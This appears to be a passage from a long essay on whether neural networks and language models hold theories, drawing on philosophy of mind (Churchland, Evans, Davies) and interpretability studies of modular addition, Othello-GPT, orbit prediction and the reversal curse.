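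### Why translation into logic is too easy

Anyone who insists on sentences can have them, because every network has an exact translation into logic. Take a unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and weights of 2 and −1, which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. One sentence describes its output *y*:

(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ > 0 and *y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂) or (2*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 0 and *y* = 0)

Together with the rules of arithmetic, this implies that *y* is 5 when *x*₁ is 3 and *x*₂ is 1. If the description has a sentence like this for every unit, and similar ones for attention and softmax, the model's output for any prompt follows logically from it. The description and its consequences form a theory in the deductive sense, and the theory is consistent because the network satisfies it.

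However, this theory is about the network's numbers, not about landmarks. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. The translation of the edited model contains no false sentences, because it correctly describes how the numbers lead to the wrong answer. A theory of where landmarks are would be false if it placed the Space Needle in Paris. A network with random weights also has a complete and consistent translation, so having a translation doesn't show that a network learned anything from training.

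Observers also supply the meaning of the symbols in a Prolog program, but they can do so word by word. Once they decide that `paris` stands for Paris and `capital_of` for a relation between cities and countries, every line of the program is a claim about the world, and so is every line it derives. If they decide what a language model's input and output words stand for, the millions of sentences describing the steps in between are still not claims about cities. Engineers can use translations of a network into such sentences to prove that its outputs stay within certain limits. For a theory of cities, they would also need tested readings of the activations, and those readings would then serve as the theory.

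### Theories as maps

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought it was a mistake to look for sentences. In essays such as *On the nature of theories* (1989), he argued that a theory is a way of dividing up activation space, and that the weights determine how it is divided.

Suppose a network with two hidden units learns to tell animals apart. Dogs produce activations near (0.8, 0.2), cats near (0.7, 0.3) and fish near (0.1, 0.9), so dogs and cats lie close together and fish lie far away. The weights leading to the output set a boundary between the furry animals and the fish, and the network classes a new animal at (0.7, 0.2) as furry because it falls on the same side as dogs. Churchland called the typical pattern on one side of such a boundary a prototype. He held that to understand something is to activate a suitable prototype, and that recognising a face and explaining an eclipse are therefore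 the same kind of achievement.

In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's work, McCauley (1993) describes Churchland's reasons for this view. Sentences express only a small part of what people know, and infants and animals know a great deal without using sentences. A network recalls things without searching through a list, and minor damage makes it slightly worse at everything instead of deleting individual entries. Churchland also uses the view to explain scientific revolutions. In Churchland's account, Christiaan Huygens proposed that light is a wave by applying a prototype he already had for sound. McCauley points out that Churchland did not explain how a scientist comes to notice such an analogy.

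Churchland also used networks to explain why simple theories are better. A network with too many hidden units can handle its training examples with a series of ad hoc solutions, which fail on new cases. Much larger networks have since generalised well, so the number of units alone doesn't determine whether a network will generalise. But a network that has found one solution for many cases seems closer to having a theory than one with a separate solution for each.

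Two networks with quite different weights can also divide up their activation spaces in much the same way. Ramsey and his co-authors found nothing in common between networks that contain the same fact, but Churchland could point to similar partitions. He thought the partitions explain why two people react alike today, and that predicting how their concepts will change as they learn requires the weights.

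Critics objected most strongly that a region of activation space, unlike a sentence, can't be true or false. Some argued that the view refutes itself, because if nobody has beliefs with the content of sentences, then Churchland's own statements are only noises and can't be true. McCauley reports two replies. The first is that cognition may aim at guiding behaviour ever more finely, with truth as a less important goal. But truth matters to anyone who has to rely on a network, because a system can perform well for a long time on a false assumption. The second reply, that the objection presupposes the theory of meaning Churchland rejects, is fair but limited. Churchland's view does leave room for something like truth, since a map can be accurate or inaccurate.

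Maps of similarity are also poorly suited to single facts. A review of Churchland's later book *Plato's Camera* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a colleague you meet on a dog walk, who points out her house. You immediately learn a link between a region for her face and a region for a place, rather than a boundary between kinds of thing. The review argues that such a link is discrete and built from parts, which is all that defenders of a language of thought mean by a sentence in the head. The findings of McCoy and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which a single point in activation space has parts of this kind.

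It is also unclear what it means for two networks to share a theory. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had no way to match the dimensions of one system's space with those of another's. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 by comparing distances within each network. If dogs lie closer to cats than to fish in both, the networks agree to that extent, however many units each has. They found that networks of different sizes, trained on the same colours, developed very similar patterns of distances. This is a practical measure of agreement, though two networks could have similar patterns for quite different subjects.

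In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Churchland's former student Matthew Brown applies the view to language models. He thinks the differences between transformers and the networks of the 1980s matter little philosophically. On his reading of Churchland, a network's activation space is its model of the world, and reasoning is the transformation of vectors in that space. Because human writing contains knowledge about the world, a map of its patterns will contain some of that knowledge secondhand.

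If that is right, language models have theories, but so does a small network that tells vowels from consonants. Churchland was willing to accept this. But knowing that a model has a theory in this broad sense is little help in deciding how far to trust it. A user would still want to know which differences in the world the map captures and whether it remains accurate for cases unlike the training data.

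### Theories as causal structure

A system might also have a theory that it can't state, if the causes inside it are arranged in the same way as the theory's axioms. Philosophers developed this idea to explain how people understand new sentences without being able to state the rules of their language. They needed a way to distinguish having a theory from merely behaving as it describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, who moves as certain equations of physics describe but doesn't need to know them to keep her balance.

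The philosopher Gareth Evans approached the problem with a very small language, which Wright (1986) uses in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* to criticise Evans's account. The language has ten names (*a*, *b* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G* and so on), which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language has a separate axiom for each sentence, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald". Another has 21 axioms. Ten give the meanings of the names, for example that *a* refers to John, and ten give the meanings of the predicates, for example that *F* applies to bald things. The last is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. The axioms for *a* and *F*, together with this last one, imply that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The truth conditions of the other 99 sentences follow in the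 same way.

There is also a version with 20 axioms, which builds the rule for combining words into each predicate. Its axiom for *F* says that *F* joined to any name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. All three theories agree about every sentence, so a speaker's judgements about what the sentences mean cannot show which of them the speaker tacitly knows. Learning, forgetting and revision can:

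| | 100 axioms | 21 axioms | 20 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sentence made of familiar words | The speaker has to learn it separately | The speaker understands it at once | The speaker understands it at once |
| The speaker loses the meaning of *a* | Ten separate losses | One loss, which affects ten sentences | One loss, which affects ten sentences |
| The way names and predicates combine changes | 100 revisions | One revision | Ten revisions |

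For the last row, suppose speakers adopt a new convention under which joining a predicate to a name denies that the predicate applies, so *Fa* now means that John is not bald. A speaker with a single rule for combining words can make one change and get all 100 sentences right. A speaker with a separate copy of the rule for each of the ten predicates could make the change for *F* and forget it for *G*.

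Evans relied on learning and loss, and Martin Davies added revision. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case that shows why Davies thought loss was not enough. A speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid, but the cells depend on shared supplies of nutrients. If one supply fails, the speaker loses a group of sentences at once, as if they had forgotten a word. The pattern of loss fits the 21 axioms, although the speaker has only a list. The problem, according to Davies, is that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells. The paper objects that nobody has ruled out a similar accident with revision.

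Wright's more basic objection was that one could keep the list of 100 axioms and add that a single brain state helps cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. This describes the same causal structure without saying that *a* refers to anyone. Wright also noticed that Evans gave his speakers only 20 internal states, one for each word, so the axiom for combining words had no role in his account, though Davies's revision test gives it one.

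Wright preferred to treat a theory of meaning like a program that explains how pigeons find their way home. Someone first works out a program that would guide a pigeon home, and scientists then discover how the bird embodies it. The bird need not have a separate state for each axiom. Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) replies that this proposal presupposes the mirror constraint, which requires the structure of the theory to match the causal structure of the speaker's ability.

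Evans denied that tacit knowledge is a kind of belief. A rat that has been sick after eating a poisonous food avoids that food, but its "belief" leads it to do nothing else. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from her children, serve it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance. Tacit knowledge of what *a* refers to is more like the rat's state, since it is used only to interpret sentences that contain *a*.

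### Can a network have tacit knowledge?

Davies published his conditions for tacit knowledge in connectionist networks in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains them with an imaginary network that completes prompts about landmarks in Paris and Berlin:

1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" do.
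2. Causal systematicity: inputs that share a pattern of meaning must lead to their outputs through a common mechanism. One mechanism should handle all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and another all those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers and fail this condition.
3. Syntactic structure: those inputs must share some physical property that engages the common mechanism.

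Davies argued that networks with distributed representations don't meet the condition of syntactic structure. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they all engage the same mechanism, so causal systematicity fails too.

Budding proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. She argues that the embedding layer of a language model, which turns words into vectors, meets this condition. Transformers may do better than she claims. A model's token table contains one vector for "coffee", and the context changes it only in later layers. Many transformers therefore have exactly the kind of shared property that Davies asked for when prompts use the same word. Budding's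 weaker condition is still necessary for synonyms and paraphrases, which may have no words in common, and whether their vectors are close enough depends on what the model has learned.

For causal systematicity, Budding relies on ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one matrix. If the edit changes a common mechanism, it should change the answers to paraphrases of the fact and leave other facts alone. ROME's edits largely do this. She calls this evidence preliminary, because some edits change too few answers or too many, and the mechanism may extend over several layers.

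Davies's nutrient case suggests another reason for caution, because an outside edit could change a group of answers together even if the model normally produces them in separate ways. The more important limit is that Budding counts a single fact as a rule. If a telephone directory listed each person under several spellings that all referred to one entry, correcting that entry would also change the number given under every spelling. Tacit knowledge of this kind goes beyond memorising prompts, but it doesn't yet amount to a theory in the way Evans's 21 axioms do, where one change to *a* alters ten sentences that say different things about John. To find the equivalent in a language model, researchers would have to change something like which country Seattle is in and see whether the model's answers about the Space Needle's country, the local currency and the national government change to match.

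### Four tests

Philosophers disagree about what a theory is, so it's more useful to test a set of weights separately for each thing people want from a theory. For example, a network could be trained on records of dropped stones, which fall about 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three.

A theory contains general laws. If the network has learned that the distance fallen grows with the square of time, it should predict about 490 metres for a ten-second fall in a vacuum, even if no stone in the training data fell for more than three seconds. A network that has stored the records and fills in the gaps between them will predict well up to three seconds and badly after that. The test is whether one structure in the network produces the right answers across many cases, including unfamiliar ones.

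Someone with a theory also draws consequences from it. If a network has the law of falling bodies and is told that a stone took two seconds to fall to the bottom of a well, it should be able to conclude that the well is about 20 metres deep. If it is then told that the well is on the Moon, it should revise that depth and every other answer that depends on the Earth's gravity.

Statability requires that the system or a researcher can write down what the network holds. The statement has to be much shorter than a list of the network's answers and still predict them, including the wrong ones. "Distance is 4.9 times the square of the time" would pass if the network's answers followed it. If the network gave wrong answers for heavy stones, the statement would have to describe that error too.

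To check a theory, people need to be able to test whether the stated law is true of falling stones and whether the network relies on it. Dropping a few hundred stones could support both claims, but a proof that the network stays within a centimetre of the law for every time between zero and ten seconds would be much stronger.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A printed physics textbook contains physical laws that anyone can check, but it can't work out their consequences. A good juggler anticipates where each ball will land and adjusts when someone throws in a heavier one, without being able to write down anything a physicist could check.

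## Do networks learn the laws behind their data?

A network that accurately predicts how far stones fall may have learned the general law, stored individual cases, or picked up many shortcuts that each work for some cases. Most researchers who look for learned laws use domains whose rules they already know, so they can compare what the network does with those rules.

### Addition on a clock

The clearest success is in modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

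The researchers then worked out from the weights how it did so. The network's token table places the numbers around a circle, much like the hours on a clock face. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the number *a* has the coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Two identities from school trigonometry turn the coordinates of *a* and *b* into those of their sum:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

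sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

A third identity gives a score for each candidate answer *c*:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle on the left is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30 degrees, so 9 has the coordinates (0, −1) and 5 has (−0.87, 0.5). For 9 + 5, the first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 2. Among the candidate answers, 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

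With 113 numbers on the circle, a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network solves this by using five circles with different step sizes. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn from the next, so an answer that is 8 too high is almost one full turn away and still scores 0.998. But on another circle the step is 35/113 of a turn, and the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores high on all five circles, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

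Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single step size, and replacing their activations with the formula's values did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any one of the five step sizes, or frequencies, from the output made the network much worse. Keeping only those five cut its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. The formula therefore captures what the network relies on, and most of what it leaves out was adding to the error.

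The network uses one mechanism for every sum here, including thousands that were not in its training data. But every number from 0 to 112 appeared in training, and the network has no token for 114. It generalised to new combinations of familiar numbers, which is easier than predicting a ten-second fall from falls of up to three seconds.

### One algorithm or several?

Networks trained on the same sums may use different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design was enough to cause this. If attention gives every token a fixed, equal share, the network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies towards 7, as does the midpoint between 8 and 6. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies the opposite way, towards 1. All three sums come to 2, so the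 network can treat the line from 1 to 7 as meaning "2". The method fails for 10 + 4, because those numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock. Using several circles again helps to make up for such failures. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

Later researchers questioned whether these are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in groups that share a frequency and found the same disc-shaped pattern in both kinds of network, including some published by Zhong and colleagues. They concluded that training does not naturally produce the version that adds angles directly. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025)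 described a template that fits all the networks they tested and resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set.

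Both sides agree that the network uses circles, but they dispute how it combines the two positions. This shared use of circles also bears on the objection from Ramsey and his co-authors that networks holding the same information have nothing in common that a theory could describe, because one short description covers these networks even though they have different weights and even different designs.

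Finding such a description can depend on having the right mathematics. Researchers had thought that networks trained on modular multiplication used a messier method, because their weights looked like a jumble of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the jumble came from an analysis suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition when numbers are written as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷. Exponents wrap around after 6, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, which is 3. When the weights are analyzed in terms of exponents, they show a few clean frequencies, and the network adds the exponents like hours on a clock. Similar periodic features appear in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), where an image-generating network learned modular addition from pictures.

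### A board reconstructed from moves

In many domains, unlike arithmetic, the laws concern things that the data never show directly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied this with Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board in which each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves such as "D6", without showing it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, the model made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

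To test whether Othello-GPT tracked the board, researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. More powerful non-linear probes cut the error to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which makes sense because the same rule then works for both colours. With these labels, linear probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time.

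The model also uses this board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 without the added vector. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes can also recover the board from models trained on several versions of the rules at once.

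A board position is a state of the game, while a law of Othello determines how states change and which moves they allow. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process, supported by earlier research, in which the model updates its internal board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its complete board becomes correct. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the internal board still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so the model seems to combine a general method with shortcuts.

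### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers have given two apparently opposite accounts of how they do it. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the models they studied use no general procedure. A small share of the neurons does most of the computation, and each responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range or a number with a certain last digit. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely, and the right answer usually gets the largest combined boost. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

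Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found evidence for a method closer to the clock. Three mid-sized models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a helix, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a straight line for overall size. When they replaced the models' activations with values calculated from a fitted helix, these had much of the same effect on the models' answers as the real activations. They proposed that the models add by rotating one number's helix by the other's, although they could not isolate the exact trigonometric steps.

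The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 is a heuristic when viewed alone, but it is also one point on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers. No single neuron in the modular addition network performs addition either. The distinction between a law and a bag of heuristics would depend on whether the pieces cover all cases uniformly or each was learned for the cases where it happened to help.

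In a later study of a larger model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and together they give 95. The component for the last digits is also active in very different texts, for example when the model has to work out the year of a journal volume. This mechanism therefore applies in many contexts, as a law must, but it is closer to an entry in an addition table than to a rule for adding any two numbers.

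### Good directions from a bad map

A system can perform a task almost perfectly without having the structure that the task seems to require. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models found valid routes between places and nearly always proposed possible turns. On the usual tests, they appeared to have learned the street map.

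The researchers instead tested whether the directions were consistent with any map. A model should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction, and a different set of continuations after routes that end at different junctions. The models did poorly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's directions, it included streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others. The flaw also made the models less reliable when a route changed. Forcing a model trained on shortest routes to make an unplanned turn about 1 per cent of the time reduced its share of valid routes to roughly two thirds.

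### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also explains falling stones and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

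Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. (Unlike the probes described so far, it retrains the model.) For Othello it works like this:

1. The researchers give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to predict these labels from a small number of move lists.
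3. They record the labels it predicts for other move lists.
4. They start again with new random labels, many times over.

A model that organises games by their boards should always give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one, so it had kept about as much of the board as its original task required.

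The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on them. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes no physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

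The test assumes that a model that has learned a law will use it when retrained on a related task, and that retraining reveals what the model has learned without damaging it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) challenged the second assumption in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment, but froze the model's weights and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the correlation with the true force was 0.91 for the probe's readings and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model's predictions. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's information about speed and distance, probably because every sun in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so a narrower solution was good enough.

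Retraining can also make the original model seem to have known more than it did. Internò and colleagues found that, for a simulation of an exploding star, the original models predicted poorly and contained almost no readable information about the gas's energy. Full fine-tuning still raised the correlation to 0.71, because the model learned the new task from scratch.

The reply weakens the negative result but does not establish that the model learned Newton's law. The linear probe's readings were off by about 25 per cent on average, and nobody tested whether changing the force inside the model would change its predicted orbits. The formula fitted to the readings contained a term in 1/*r*², but also terms that do not belong in Newton's law. Force may also have been an awkward target because it depends on the planet's mass, and the planet's path reveals little about that mass. A heavy planet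 and a light one follow nearly the same path around the same sun.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training instead. The original model received positions as tokens, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate, and at the start of training had no information about which values were close together. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their models coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

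These models learned different things depending on how many past positions they could use. When a model could use 100, linear probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could use only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.999 (1 would be perfect), and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian models predicted better over long stretches, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

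If this reading is correct, the original question was too narrow. Kepler's ellipses are a general law of orbits, so a model that uses them has learned a law, though not the one that explains the force. The simulations also made the Newtonian result easier to get, because every sun has the same mass and the force therefore depends only on the planet's position. With suns of different masses, two past positions would not be enough to predict the next one. The evidence again comes from probes. Liu and colleagues concede that such a network doesn't output Newton's equations and that researchers have to know what to look for.

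### Can a right answer have a tangled basis?

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2025 that standard training tends to produce what they call fractured, entangled representations. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and "entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect one another.

Researchers compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by computing a colour for every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the software bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them. The researchers trained others in the standard way to reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced practically identical pictures but differed in their internal structure. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing one weight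 might open the mouth or close an eye, and the two halves of the face stayed symmetrical. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture, so it had reproduced a symmetrical image without representing the symmetry.

This shows that correct output does not imply a good theory, but it is weak evidence about large models. A network trained on one picture has nothing to generalise to, so nothing in its training favours symmetry over a point-by-point copy. The modular addition networks, which came from standard training, are neither fractured nor entangled in this way. Kumar and his co-authors present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

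Many interpretability researchers work on a more hopeful assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to its strong form, humans with enough time and good tools can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system with "implicit explanatory knowledge", at least if the system's complexity is within some limit. According to its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Both forms would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, but they do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless some version of it holds.

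The multiplication result is encouraging for this view because a network that looked incomprehensible turned out to use mathematics that people have known for centuries. But this also limits the evidence, since in nearly every success so far, researchers recognised a law they already knew. The principle also applies only where there is an explanation to find. A network might consist of ten thousand shortcuts, each easy to understand, with no general law to extract.

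### What makes training produce a law

Modular addition is the clearest case of a network replacing a list of answers with a law, because Nanda and colleagues followed the network throughout its training. Early on, it got all its training sums right but still failed on others, so it must have memorised the answers. The circles developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new sums barely changed. Then the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The main cause seems to be weight decay, a training penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero. A single mechanism that handles every sum needs smaller weights than thousands of separate answers do. Without weight decay or some similar penalty, the networks never switched to the general mechanism. With more training sums, accuracy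 on new sums improved without the delay.

A network is therefore more likely to learn a law when the data contain too many different cases to memorise easily. Variety seems to matter as well as quantity. In the taxi study, models trained on random walks through the streets coped with detours much better than those trained on the shortest routes, presumably because the shortest routes rarely pass through awkward places. Othello-GPT predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time after training on championship games, compared with 0.01 per cent after training on random ones, although the random set was also well over a hundred times larger.

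The training task determines which regularities are useful to learn. A network can predict legal moves by tracking only part of the board, and it can predict an orbit from a long record by fitting an ellipse, without computing the force. Larger models and more data of the same kind won't necessarily change this, because a shortcut that never fails in training produces no errors for training to correct. Liu and colleagues got their models to encode force by taking away the long record they needed to fit an ellipse.

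Language models probably learn laws in some areas and shortcuts in others, since their training text covers some subjects in great variety and others hardly at all. Testing a model on cases outside its training data could show which it has learned, but if it was trained on much of the internet, it can be hard to find a case that is certain to be new.

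## Do language models draw the consequences of what they store?

Researchers who want a case that no model has met in training can invent one. They teach a model a made-up fact and then ask for something that follows from it, which tests whether the model can draw consequences from what it holds. A knowledge base passes whenever it has the right rule:

```
parent_of(mary, tom).
child_of(X, Y) :- parent_of(Y, X).
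```

The program can now derive that Tom is Mary's child, and it will do the same for every parent fact added later. Even without the rule, it can use the first line to find either person from the other. `parent_of(mary, X)` returns Tom, and `parent_of(X, tom)` returns Mary.

### Facts that run one way

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". One set of facts appeared only with the description first, in 30 wordings each. For these, the model supplied the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. For facts that appeared only with the name first, it supplied the right description from the name 50.0 per cent of the time. It never supplied the right name from the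 description, and assigned that name no higher probability than a random one. Neither training on more data nor adding other facts in both orders helped.

The same gap appeared for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues asked it for the children of the parents it had named, it was right 33 per cent of the time. For example, it gave Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son is. GPT-4 may have scored lower on the children because it had learned to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

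The likely cause is the training procedure. Training on a sentence that ends in "Uriah Hawthorne" shifts the weights so that this name becomes more probable after the description, but it doesn't teach the model what should come after the name. ROME's edits work in only one direction for a similar reason. Berglund and colleagues concede that this isn't a pure test of deduction, because a language model learns to predict what people write and could infer something without outputting it. But people often write a fact both ways round, so a model that had learned this pattern should have assigned the reversed sentence at least a slightly higher probability.

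Models trained in the ordinary way can still fail to infer the reverse of a fact they have learned. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about invented entities, giving 19,800 of them in both directions and the other 200 in only one. The model got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right. A Prolog programmer would have needed 20 rules, one for each relation, to derive them. Gemma 3 4B, a language model from 2025, also scored near zero on reversals after ordinary fine-tuning.

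Gemma did better when training sometimes hid the first name in a sentence and made the model fill it in. It then answered 45 per cent of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly. But its activations for a fact and for the reverse of that fact remained far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the reverse as a second entry rather than deriving it from the first, although they can't rule out a non-linear link between the two.

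In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that even a single-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts if the training data take a suitable form. A language model with a billion parameters, trained the same way, got half of its reversals right.

### Using a fact without stating it

A model can also recall a fact without being able to do anything else with it. In the part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) also used biographies of invented people, 100,000 in this case. Once small transformers could state nearly everyone's birth date and university subject, the researchers trained them to answer simple questions that depend on those facts. They used up to half of the people as training examples and tested the models on the rest. They made up a "luckiness" ranking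 of the subjects so that no model could have seen the answers elsewhere.

| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Answer after writing out the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even-numbered month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is this person's subject luckier than that one's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

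These figures come from training on 50,000 people. With 10,000 people, the model's immediate answers to the first question were only 76 per cent correct, although it had just 12 months to sort into odd and even. On the luckiness question, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models did barely better than guessing even with 2.5 million training examples. Practice with written-out facts did not help the models answer later without them.

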